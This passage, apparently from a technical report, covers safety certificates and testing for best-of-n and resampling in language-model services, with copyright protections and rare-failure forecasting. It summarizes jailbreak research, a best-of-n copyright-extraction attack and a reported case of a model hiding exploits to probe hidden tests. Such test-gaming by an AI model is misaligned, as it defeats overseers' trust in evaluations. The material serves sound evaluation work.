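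A certificate for the filter can supply some of this evidence. Lamb and colleagues bound a safety judge's error rate on the outputs of a fixed generator, averaged over a prompt distribution. Their bound holds for all the judges under consideration at once, so an operator can choose a judge after looking at the certification data. Accepting a failure counts as an error, so if the judge errs on at most 1% of candidates, a system with one try returns a failure in at most 1% of requests, and a system with four tries in at most 4%. This helps with a model that fails on 10% of prompts, but adds nothing for one that fails once in a million draws. The certificate covers only the judge inside the loop, which evaluates candidates straight from the generator. A second judge that monitors the returned answers evaluates a different distribution and needs its own certificate.

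### Evidence on selection for safety

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers to try to make language models behave badly. One of their systems drew 16 candidate responses, ranked them with a reward model trained on people's judgements of harm, and showed the attacker the two it ranked least harmful. They call this rejection sampling, although the system ranks a fixed batch, as best-of-n does.

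The system that used a reward model to select its answers was the hardest to attack at all three sizes tested, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. A model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning with the same reward model was easier to attack, but it became harder to attack as it grew, while the selecting system did not. Much of the selecting system's harmlessness came from evasive answers. The comparison also favours selection because it scored harmlessness with the same kind of reward model used to select the answers. The experiment included fewer than 1,500 attacks at each size, which was enough to reveal large differences between systems but too few to measure rare failures.

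More recent methods include a safety constraint in the score. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use a small calibration set to decide how heavily to penalize unsafe answers. Best-of-n with this score gave the best results of the methods they tried without retraining the model, and came close to fine-tuning. Its density ratio is still at most n. For methods that choose each token by score, Chittepu and colleagues call their construction a heuristic and claim no exact guarantee.

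Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger-sounding result in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. Their system, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a safety budget and deducts from it for unsafe content as the text grows. In the theory, an answer that exhausts the budget receives an infinite penalty. If any way of generating answers has a finite average penalty, the best way must stay within the budget with probability 1, because any chance of exceeding it would make the average infinite.

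The theorem describes an ideal policy that never exceeds the budget, and the actual program only approximates it. InferenceGuard runs a beam search with a large finite penalty, and can use a small network to predict whether an unfinished answer will stay within the budget. On a standard set of safety prompts, 91.04% of its answers stayed within the budget when the base model was Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training. With the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3, all of them did. The theorem also takes the cost function as the definition of safety, so it doesn't cover harmful text that the function scores as safe. Ji and colleagues leave open whether their guarantees hold against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training.

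If a batch contains no safe continuation, InferenceGuard also blocks the tokens that the failed candidates used at each position and samples again. The new candidates do not follow the base model's distribution, so nε, kᵐ and other limits that assume they do no longer apply.

### Prompts that defeat best-of-n

Even a perfect scorer cannot return a safe answer if every candidate is harmful. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how an attacker could cause this. It treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one with initial weight α. Prompt text that resembles the ill-behaved component's writing increases that component's weight, because it makes the component a more likely source of the conversation so far.

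The main assumption is that the two components remain distinguishable, however many sentences the ill-behaved one has produced. The KL divergence of its next-sentence distribution from the other component's must be more than β on average. Each sentence from the ill-behaved component in the prompt then raises that component's log-odds by at least β on average. If it starts with a weight of α, it outweighs the other component after roughly log(1/α)/β sentences. Making a behavior a thousand times rarer in the unprompted model therefore adds only 6.9/β sentences to the prompt an attacker needs.

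For best-of-n with a scorer that always prefers the best-behaved candidate, Wolf and colleagues' theorem adds log(n)/β sentences to the prompt. The output can still be well-behaved if the model's well-behaved component generates any of the n candidates, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance of generating a single one. Each further sentence in the prompt divides that chance by about e^β, so log(n)/β sentences cancel the factor of n. In an experiment on how Llama 2 13B chat describes its own agreeableness, they estimated β at about 20, which means best-of-16 adds 0.14 sentences and best-of-1,000 adds 0.35. A fixed system prompt that asks for good behavior adds more, because the added length is proportional to the length of the system prompt. In the experiment, it delayed the change in behavior by about one sentence.

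The conclusion holds only if the ill-behaved component behaves badly nearly every time, but the theorem as stated assumes only that it behaves badly on average. If a fifth of that component's outputs were acceptable, best-of-16 would find an acceptable one 97% of the time. The estimate of β is also indirect, because nobody can extract the two components from a real model. The experiment substituted a version of the model fine-tuned to behave badly for the ill-behaved component.

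The result is consistent with the nε limit because a model that fits the assumptions cannot have a small ε on every prompt. Adding best-of-n to a base model that has no certificate against attackers will not give it one.

### VALID, a loop with a certificate for every prompt

Emde and colleagues' certificate for single-topic chatbots does hold for every prompt, and its proof includes the resampling loop. In their method, VALID, a large model L writes the answers, and the small topic-only model, called the guide G, helps check them. For a prompt x, the system draws an answer y of N tokens from L and accepts it if

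log₂(L(y | x)/G(y)) ≤ k·N.

The operator sets k, the number of bits per token by which the two models may differ. After T rejections, the system abstains.

The test rejects an answer that L finds much more likely than G does, such as tax advice from a medical chatbot. The allowance grows with N because the gap between the models also grows with N. Emde and colleagues give an example where L assigns every token a probability of 0.1, while G assigns 0.05 to each token of an on-topic answer and 0.01 to each token of an off-topic one. The gap is 1 bit per token on topic and 3.3 bits off topic, so a threshold of k = 2 separates on-topic from off-topic answers at any length.

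The certificate states that for every prompt, the probability that the system returns y is at most

2^(kN) · T · G(y).

On a single try, the system returns y only if L writes it and the test accepts it. The test accepts y only if L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN)·G(y), so the chance of returning y on one try is at most 2^(kN)·G(y). With T tries, the chance is at most T times that. The limit does not depend on the prompt because G never receives it. In the example, the limit for a ten-token off-topic answer is about 10⁻¹⁴ with one try and 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ with 16.

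The proof needs the cap on tries because an uncapped loop has a density ratio of 1/w, which has no fixed limit. Raising the cap from one try to 16 weakens the certificate by only 4 bits, which the operator can offset for a 100-token answer by lowering k by 0.04. Emde and colleagues found that further tries greatly increased the acceptance of on-topic answers and barely weakened the certificate.

VALID was tested on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The guides had between 34 and 184 million parameters, and the main models had 2 or 8 billion. With k set so that the test rejected 10% of on-topic texts, 95% of the off-topic texts in all three experiments had limits below 10⁻¹⁰. In the medical experiment, the typical limit was about 24 orders of magnitude below the main model's probability of giving the same text under an ordinary prompt.

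VALID rejects a larger share of useful answers when its certificate is stricter. To keep the limit for every off-topic text in the medical test set below 10⁻⁵, VALID had to reject 15% of on-topic answers when allowed one try. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions, the main model alone scored 73.4%. When a question counted only if the model answered it correctly and VALID accepted the answer, the score fell to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

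VALID limits the probability of each forbidden output separately, so small limits can still allow a large total. If a trillion different texts all give the same forbidden advice and each has a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the limits add up to 100, which is no constraint because a probability can't exceed 1. An operator could try to limit the total directly by multiplying the guide's probability of writing any forbidden text of N tokens by T·2^(kN). But with k = 1 and N = 100, 2^(kN) is about 10³⁰, so the guide's probability would have to be below about 10⁻³⁰, which is too small for any test to establish.

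The guide also evaluates the answer without the question. Emde and colleagues describe a tax chatbot for which "Once a year" is an acceptable answer about tax reports, but VALID may also accept it as an answer to "How often should I shower?" A small guide may be unable to distinguish a true medical statement from its opposite, so they present VALID as a way to keep a model on topic, not to ensure that it gives good advice.

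If an operator runs VALID n times and returns the highest-scoring result, the limit for each forbidden output becomes n·T·2^(kN)·G(y). With n = 16 and T = 4, selection and resampling together raise the limit 64-fold, or by 6 bits. This matters little if the original limit for a forbidden output is 10⁻²⁰, but more if it is just below the tolerated rate.

### Near access-freeness and copyright

VALID adapts a method that Vyas and colleagues designed for copyright. The method compares the deployed model with a safe model that never saw a given copyrighted work in training. The deployed model is k-near access-free if, for every work and every prompt, no output is more than 2ᵏ times as likely as under the safe model for that work. It is then at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the safe model to copy the work. Here k is measured in bits over the whole output, not per token. A model that never saw a long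 text is extremely unlikely to reproduce it, so the probability of copying can be very small even when k is large. Vyas and colleagues also have a version for average divergence, which needs the condition on stray log ratios described earlier.

Training a separate safe model for each work would take far too much computation, so one method splits the training data in two and trains one model on each half. If each work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for it. The rejection algorithm draws outputs from the main model until it finds one whose probability under that model is at most 2ᵏ times its probability under each of the two half-trained models.

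With an acceptance rate w, the guarantee for that prompt is k + log₂(1/w) bits. The first term comes from the acceptance test and the second from the loop. If an operator sets k so that half of all outputs pass, the loop adds 1 bit. As with VALID, a cap of T tries would ensure that the loop adds at most log₂ T bits on any prompt, provided the system abstains when every try fails.

Vyas and colleagues tested the method on an image model trained on 50,000 small photographs plus many copies of two extra images, which stood in for copyrighted works. With k = 500, the algorithm accepted 96.5% of the generated images, and none of 2,000 returned images was a copy. A guarantee of about 500 bits allows a copy to be up to about 10¹⁵⁰ times as likely as it would be from a model trained without access to the original. Vyas and colleagues estimate that such a model would produce an exact copy with probability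 of only about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so the bound on exact copying is still tiny. That calculation doesn't extend to close copies, which are more likely than exact ones and can still infringe copyright.

Best-of-n adds log₂ n bits to k, so best-of-16 adds 4. If the safe model would reproduce a passage with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰ and k is 50, best-of-16 raises the limit on the probability of copying it from 2⁻¹⁵⁰ to 2⁻¹⁴⁶. A one-in-a-million safety certificate is only about 20 bits, so losing 4 bits removes a fifth of it.

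Vyas and colleagues also define a model that gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of its probabilities under the two models trained on separate halves of the data. If only one of those two has memorized a work, the combined model will rarely reproduce it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) extends this idea to a group of models when at least s of them are safe but it is unknown which. In each round, the system draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely the other models are to write it. The chance of returning a particular output in one round is then the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it.

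That average cannot exceed the average over the s safest models, so with a cap of R rounds, the failure probability is at most R times the average failure rate of those s models. If three of five models fail at most once in a million draws and R is 10, the system fails at most ten times in a million, even if the other two always fail. The guarantee is lost if one prompt makes all five models fail. The system can also abstain often, because different models may give the same long answer very different probabilities.

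*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that always returns an answer. The variant tracks acceptance probabilities after failed attempts and excludes models it identifies as unsafe. Because it must always answer, it cannot stop after a fixed number of rounds and needs a different proof from the one that gives the factor R.

### Cohen's objection and the clean-room alternative

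Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that near access-freeness alone does not prevent copying. In one of his constructions, the safe model returns k random bits, and the deployed model answers prompt number x with k bits of its training data, starting at position x. Every string of k bits has probability 2⁻ᵏ under the safe model, so the deployed model satisfies the definition. A user who works through the prompts still recovers the entire training set. For k below 1, the deployed model can return slightly biased random bits, and the user repeats each prompt until the bias is clear. The definition limits the density ratio to 2ᵏ for one answer, but only to 2^(km) for m answers together.

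Another construction needs only one prompt. Suppose the training procedure stores every work in a table, indexed by a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. When a user enters the description, the half-trained model that saw the work returns it with certainty, and the other model gives it a tiny probability. All other outputs have probability zero under the first model, so the work is the only output for which the smaller of the two probabilities is above zero. After rescaling, the combined model returns it every time. This is consistent with Vyas and colleagues' theorem, because k depends on how much the two models overlap on the prompt, and here they hardly overlap. If the operator uses the rejection algorithm instead, the loop may never finish.

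Cohen also reviews an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image models with this kind of protection. The attacker repeats a prompt and keeps the image most similar to a target work, which is best-of-n with similarity as the score. In one experiment, the copying rate rose from 0.40% for a single image to 13.64%. With prompts optimized for the attack, it rose from 8.52% to 77.36%. The original theorem does not directly apply to the tested system, which fixed the share of images it accepted instead of fixing k. Cohen still considers the results strong evidence of weakness.

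His alternative covers everything a user does with the model, including any number of prompts and later edits. In a hypothetical "clean room", the user works with a model trained without a given copyrighted work or anything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, in the clean room for each work, they copy that work or any other work absent from the training data with probability at most β. Training provides clean-room protection at level κ if every β-blameless user copies with probability at most κ when using the real model.

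Cohen proves that differentially private training provides this protection. Such training limits how much any single item can affect the result: adding or removing one item multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most eᵃ, plus a small δ. The theorem also requires a "golden" dataset, in which no more than one item derives from any copyrighted work. If the dataset gives access to N copyrighted works, then

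κ = (eᵃ·N + 1)·β + N·δ.

For a = 5, N = 200,000 and negligible δ, the risk of copying is about 30 million times β. By Cohen's formula, a user who accepts a 10% risk would need a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, not the 10⁻⁶ he gives for this case. He conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, though nobody can check this for a particular user. He also thinks it is impossible to build a golden dataset large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch, and that fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items is more realistic.

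An operator can treat best-of-n as part of what the user does, so it doesn't weaken the formula for κ. It can raise β instead, because a user who chooses among 16 outputs in the clean room may be up to 16 times as likely to copy something by accident. The scorer must also be independent of the protected works. A reward model trained on the same books could give copied passages higher scores, and the language model's privacy guarantee would not cover that.

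### Conformal language modeling

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) guarantees that a set of candidates usually contains a good answer, whereas the methods above limit how often a bad output appears. The system draws candidates one at a time and discards any whose estimated quality is too low or that are too similar to one already in the set. It stops when a confidence score for the set is high enough or it reaches the limit on draws. In the simplest case, where each draw has a known 30% chance of being acceptable, nine draws contain at least one acceptable answer with probability above 95%.

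Real success rates are unknown and vary between prompts, so Quach and colleagues calibrate the thresholds for quality, similarity and stopping together. For each combination of thresholds, they run the complete procedure on prompts with known answers and measure the miss rate, which is how often the final set contains no acceptable answer. They then use a statistical test, corrected for the number of combinations tried, to keep only those whose miss rate is convincingly below the target. Calibrating the rules separately could fail because a stricter quality rule might discard the only acceptable candidate, when the stopping threshold had been set on the assumption that this candidate would be kept.

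The resulting guarantee has two probabilities. For example, with 95% confidence in the calibration, the set contains an acceptable answer for at least 90% of new prompts from the same distribution. In experiments on X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 draws per prompt, the average miss rate stayed at or below the target.

This approach suits error rates of a few percent. To certify a miss rate of at most 5% for one combination of thresholds at 95% confidence, an operator needs at least 59 calibration prompts without a miss. Certifying a miss rate of one in a million would require about three million such prompts.

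Quach and colleagues point out that the guarantee reveals little about individual responses. Suppose every set contains five answers, exactly one of them acceptable. The guarantee then holds for every prompt, but a user who picks an answer at random is wrong 80% of the time, and a scorer that gives high scores to a particular kind of mistake could pick a wrong answer every time. The other four answers could also be dangerous, because the guarantee requires only one acceptable answer. To certify a single returned answer, the operator would have to include the final choice in the calibrated procedure and count a miss whenever the chosen answer is unacceptable.

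Quach and colleagues also offer a guarantee for parts of answers, such as single findings in an X-ray report. The system highlights sentences whose confidence exceeds a threshold, and the guarantee limits how often at least one highlighted sentence is wrong. Because it covers all highlighted sentences at once, a user or scorer can pick any of them without weakening it. The threshold is calibrated on all 20 candidates, including those the system would have discarded or never drawn, so the guarantee holds wherever sampling stops. In the experiments, however, a sentence counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a sentence in a human-written reference, so a wrong sentence could count as correct.

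## Testing the system that selects

A deployed product may select among outputs at several points, including some that its operator would not think of as selection. Before testing the product or applying an existing certificate to it, the operator has to find these points and check whether the system returns one of n ordinary draws from the base model.

### Where selection happens

Some products offer a mode that runs the model several times in parallel on one request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses parallel computation. This description fits both a system that returns the best of several answers and one that reads them all and writes a new answer. The nε bound does not cover a newly written answer. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the "ultra" setting coordinates four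 agents by default, and a related feature for developers combines the work of several agents into one response. The combined text is a new sample, generated from a prompt that contains the agents' work, so a certificate would have to cover such prompts.

A small programming choice can also determine whether the bound applies. Welleck and colleagues give an example program that generates five proofs with each of several instructions, such as "prove by induction", then asks the model which proof is best and returns its reply. The bound does not apply because the reply is new text. If the program instead read only the chosen proof's number from the reply and returned that proof unchanged, the failure probability would be at most the sum of the limits for all the proofs, each under its own instruction.

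Majority voting returns the most common answer. The nε bound applies to it, but whether voting raises or lowers the failure rate depends on the prompt. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them a failure, and the system takes 15 votes. Voting lowers the failure rate to 21% if the base model fails 40% of the time, but raises it to 79% if the base model fails 60% of the time.

Coding agents often retry until their tests pass, and earlier attempts may reveal information about the tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same agent program. In some cases the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. Later attempts that use such information are not independent draws from the base model.

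Users also select outputs when they press "regenerate" and keep the answer they prefer. The new answer may come from a different model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that when GPT-5.6's safeguards block a request, users can retry it on a less capable model. A certificate for the whole exchange then has to add the failure limits of both models.

Training a model on selected outputs builds the shift into its weights, where a later operator cannot see it. Gui and colleagues, for example, train a model to imitate its own best-of-n answers. If a model imitates its best-of-16 answers perfectly, running best-of-16 on it with the same scorer is equivalent to running best-of-256 on the original, because the winner is the best of 16 answers that were each the best of 16. A certificate for the original model would then weaken by a factor of up to 256, even though the deployed system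 draws only 16 candidates.

### What developers have tested

In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI called the safety results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for gpt-5-thinking-pro, the parallel version, and did not rerun the evaluations on that version. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without a system card or any known safety evaluations. A later edit to the post adds that Pro models had lacked system cards since at least o3-pro.

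For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI again treated single-run results as strong proxies in general, but tested the Pro version separately where it judged that the parallel setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80% when refusals did not count as successes, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%, so relying on the single-run result would have wrongly put Pro below the baseline. On a set of biochemistry tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and the Pro version scored 39.26%, which was 8.29 points above GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI had decided beforehand to investigate only a jump of 30%.

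These tests measure capability, which parallel runs usually improve. For example, OpenAI reported at the launch of GPT-5.6 that the default four-agent version of Sol, the largest model in the family, scored 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of writing software exploits. A single agent scored 71.2%.

A single-run result is a less reliable proxy for behavior such as refusing a request, because selection can make the behavior more or less common depending on the scorer. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, so about 0.047% would. If a system generated 16 such outputs and returned one, up to 0.74% of its responses could violate the policy if the scorer ranked violations highest, or almost none if it ranked them last.

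The later card for GPT-5.6 describes a method that could settle such questions. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, generated a new final reply to each with GPT-5.6 Sol, and labelled the replies automatically. From these it forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. To check the method, OpenAI ran the same simulation with the older GPT-5.5 and found that the simulated rates typically differed from those in real traffic by a factor of 1.2. An operator could test a parallel mode by running the complete selection procedure for each final reply instead of sampling a single reply.

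The evaluations in that card leave out OpenAI's production filters, so OpenAI treats the results as measures of the model's underlying behavior. It had said of GPT-5.5 that it expected lower violation rates in production. Leaving out a filter usually makes a test overstate the violation rate in production, but leaving out a selection step can make it understate the rate, because the scorer may prefer the outputs that fail.

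Some newer results cover several attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts a model as passing a jailbreak test that allows n attempts only if none of them gets unsafe help. This matches the worst case for best-of-n, in which the scorer picks a failure whenever there is one. However, the attackers adapt to the model's answers, so the result also depends on which prompts they choose. Gray Swan separately tested attacks hidden in web pages, files and other material. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

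The average success rate for a single attempt is not enough to calculate the success rate over several. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. If every task had the same 55.9% chance on each attempt, four attempts would have solved 96.2%. The model evidently solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. For the same reason, multiplying the average failure rate by the number of samples, n, may greatly overestimate the failure rate after selection.

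The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to evaluating systemic risks in conditions that match the model's expected use, for instance with equivalent tools and scaffolding (the software that calls the model and handles its outputs). The code also mentions adjusting test-time computation so that evaluators do not underestimate the model. On a natural reading, a developer that plans to serve best-of-16 should use the same setup in its evaluations.

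### How many runs a test needs

If a system fails with probability δ, the chance that N independent runs contain no failure is (1 − δ)^N. This drops to 5% when N is about 3/δ. A test with no failures in N runs therefore establishes, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. (The two-sided interval used earlier is slightly stricter and gives 3.7/N.)

Suppose an operator wants to certify a failure rate of at most δ = 0.001 for a best-of-16 service. There are two ways to do it:

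- Test the base model to δ/16, or 0.0000625, and apply the nε bound. This takes about 48,000 outputs without a failure.
- Test the full system to δ. This takes about 3,000 requests without a failure, each of which generates 16 candidates, so again about 48,000 outputs.

Both tests need the same number of draws because a batch of 16 candidates contains no failure with probability (1 − ε)¹⁶, so 3,000 batches are equivalent to 48,000 separate draws. The tests differ in what they can detect. The next table assumes a base model that fails once in 10,000 draws, which is too often to pass the base-model test.

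| Effect of the scorer | System failure rate | Chance that the base-model test passes | Chance that the system test passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a failure whenever there is one | 0.0016 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Does not affect the failure rate | 0.0001 | 0.8% | 74% |
| Cuts failures to a tenth | 0.00001 | 0.8% | 97% |

The base-model test's result holds for any scorer, but it doesn't reflect how much a good scorer improves the answers. The system test does measure the current scorer's effect, so its result no longer applies if the scorer changes. The system test also needs far fewer labels, which matters if people do the judging, because they judge only the 3,000 returned answers instead of all 48,000 outputs.

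If a program judges the answers and misses 20% of failures, both limits rise by a quarter. The program should also be independent of the scorer, because a model that selects a bad answer by scoring it too highly will probably also miss the failure when it acts as judge. Detection can largely determine the result. When METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

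An operator must fix the number of runs in advance. A system that fails at exactly the rate δ has a 5% chance of passing, but repeating the whole test until it passes, up to ten times, is a form of selection that raises the chance to 40%. The operator can choose beforehand to allow one failure, but the test then needs about 4,700 requests instead of 3,000.

The 3/N limit also applies only to the prompts and settings in the test. On a set of very hard hacking tasks, GPT-6 Astra never attacked the planted targets outside its assignment, but OpenAI cautioned that this did not show the model would respect every boundary in real use. In another evaluation, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. A base-model test of that size with no failures would be large enough for the best-of-16 example, but only for similar tasks.

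### Reusing one set of outputs for every n

An operator who has not yet chosen n does not need a separate test for each value. It is enough to draw N outputs for a prompt from the base model, score them all and label the failures. The operator then ranks the outputs from the lowest score (rank 1) to the highest (rank N), and gives the output at rank i the weight

C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimated failure rate under best-of-n is the total weight of the failures.

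The weight is the share of all possible batches of n outputs in which output i wins. Output i wins when the other n − 1 outputs in the batch all have lower ranks, and there are C(i − 1, n − 1) ways to choose those. Each batch, taken alone, is a set of n independent draws, so the estimate is right on average for every n up to N. Starting with the top rank's weight, n/N, and multiplying by (i − n + 1)/i at each step from rank i + 1 to rank i avoids the large factorials.

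The weights for six outputs are as follows.

| n | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 | Rank 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the only failure is at rank 4, the estimated failure rate is 17% for a single draw, 20% for best-of-2, 15% for best-of-3 and zero for best-of-5. If the only failure is at rank 6, the estimates are 17%, 33%, 50% and 83%. For best-of-6, the estimate is always 0 or 100%, whatever the true rate, because it depends only on the highest-scoring output. The error grows as n approaches N because the weight falls on fewer outputs.

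A standard result guarantees that the variance of such an average is no larger than with N/n separate batches. With 48,000 outputs for one prompt, the estimate for best-of-16 is therefore at least as precise as one from 3,000 runs of the real system. For best-of-1,000, the guaranteed precision is that of only 48 runs, and if the top-ranked output is a failure, it alone adds 2.1 percentage points to the estimate.

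With a pass-or-fail verifier, the same reasoning gives the probability that at least one of n candidates passes, known as pass@n. If c of the N outputs pass, the estimate is 1 − C(N − c, n)/C(N, n). OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 16 times on each of a set of hacking challenges and reported pass@12. By this formula, a challenge scores 0% with no successful runs, 75% with one and 95% with two, so one lucky run can change its score by 75 points. The average over many challenges is more stable, but 16 runs are too few to estimate pass@12 reliably on any one of them.

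The operator must rank outputs separately for each prompt and then average the estimates. The simplest way to get a certificate is to divide the outputs into separate batches of n before looking at the scores, then apply the 3/N rule to the winners, where N is the number of batches. The rank weights are better for comparing values of n and finding where the failure rate begins to rise. They cannot replace full runs of a tree search or of an agent that reads its earlier attempts, because the candidates in those systems are not independent.

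### Forecasting rarer failures

Testing for a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million requests. With best-of-16, that means generating 48 million outputs. Jones and colleagues' forecasting method needs far fewer prompts, but it relies on an assumption about the most dangerous prompts to make up for the missing data.

For each test prompt, the method measures p, the probability that the model's output shows the bad behavior, and converts it to a score, −log(−log p). It assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line. This holds for a large class of distributions whose extremes follow the Gumbel distribution. The method fits the line to the ten highest scores and extends it. On the extended line, the logarithm of the worst prompt's probability shrinks toward zero by the same factor each time the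 number of prompts grows tenfold.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in prompts multiplied the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. Applying the same factor for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000.

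Jones and colleagues tested the method with two Claude models and their base versions, on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores.

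Such a forecast relies on deployment prompts coming from the same distribution as the test prompts, which isn't the case when an attacker adapts to the model's answers. The test set must also be large enough to reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. Because the fit uses only ten prompts, a few unusual ones can change it considerably. The experiments extrapolated to up to a thousand times as many prompts, so they don't support longer extrapolations.

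The assumed straight line cannot in general hold both before and after selection. In the next table, direct sampling follows the line exactly, and the scorer picks a failure whenever the candidates include one. The forecast in the third column uses only the system's values for 100 and 1,000 prompts.

| Worst prompt among | Direct sampling | Forecast for best-of-16 | True value for best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
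| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.0016% | 0.0016% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 11% | 24% |

The forecast for 100,000 prompts is less than half the true value. It would be safer to forecast the base model's probability p and then apply 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, though any error in the base forecast would still carry over to the result.

In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues computed the probability that the model writes one specific harmful sentence, instead of sampling outputs. For best-of-n, an operator could multiply that probability by n·u^(n−1), where u is the sentence's score quantile, to estimate the probability that the system returns the sentence. The operator would need an accurate value of u, which can be estimated from the scores of ordinary outputs for the same prompt.

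The method extrapolates to more prompts at a fixed n, but it does not predict what happens at a larger n. Failures that the scorer rates too highly can dominate the selected outputs as n grows, even if tests at small n looked safe.

### When to test again

A change to the service can invalidate one kind of test and leave the other intact.

| Change | Base-model test with the nε bound | Full-system test |
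|---|---|---|
| Model weights, system prompt, temperature or length limit | Repeat | Repeat |
| Scorer or its version | Still valid | Repeat |
| Number of candidates or retry cap | Recalculate the limit | Repeat |
| Later attempts can read earlier ones, or the system merges answers | Bound no longer applies | Repeat |
| Some retries go to a different model | Test that model as well | Repeat |
| Fine-tuning on selected outputs | Repeat | Repeat |
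| Different users or kinds of prompts | Repeat, unless the limit holds for every prompt | Repeat, unless the limit holds for every prompt |
| Definition of a failure | Relabel the stored outputs | Relabel the stored outputs |

Even reducing n calls for a new system test, because choosing from a larger batch may have been preventing failures. An operator who has kept the base model's outputs can check a new scorer by rescoring those outputs instead of generating new ones. But an operator who compares many scorers this way should confirm the chosen one on fresh outputs, since it may have done well by luck.

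A model's name often doesn't identify exactly what was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) explains that, after an update in August 2026, ChatGPT used a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while the coding product Codex kept the July version under the same name. Results also depend on settings. In the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported each score at whichever level of reasoning effort gave the highest result, and noted that outputs in ChatGPT may differ slightly because of ChatGPT's system prompt and tools. For a safety claim, the operator should report the result at the setting users get, or the worst result at any setting they can choose.

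A claim from a full-system test of the best-of-16 service could read:

> For prompts sampled from our August traffic, at most 0.1% of the service's answers are failures under our written policy, with 95% confidence. We sent 3,000 requests and found no failures. The result applies to the August version of the base model at temperature 1.0, with system prompt 4 and a limit of 2,000 tokens. The service draws 16 independent candidates, returns the one that version 2 of our reward model scores highest, and makes no retries.

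A claim from the base-model test would leave out the reward model:

> We drew 48,000 outputs from the base model, using the settings listed above and prompts sampled from our August traffic, and found no failures. This implies, with 95% confidence, that the model fails in at most 0.00625% of outputs on such prompts. Any system that draws 16 independent outputs per request, makes no retries and returns one of the outputs unchanged therefore fails in at most 0.1% of answers, whatever scorer it uses.

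Both limits apply to a single answer. If users can regenerate an answer up to four times, the operator should state a limit of 0.5% per request.
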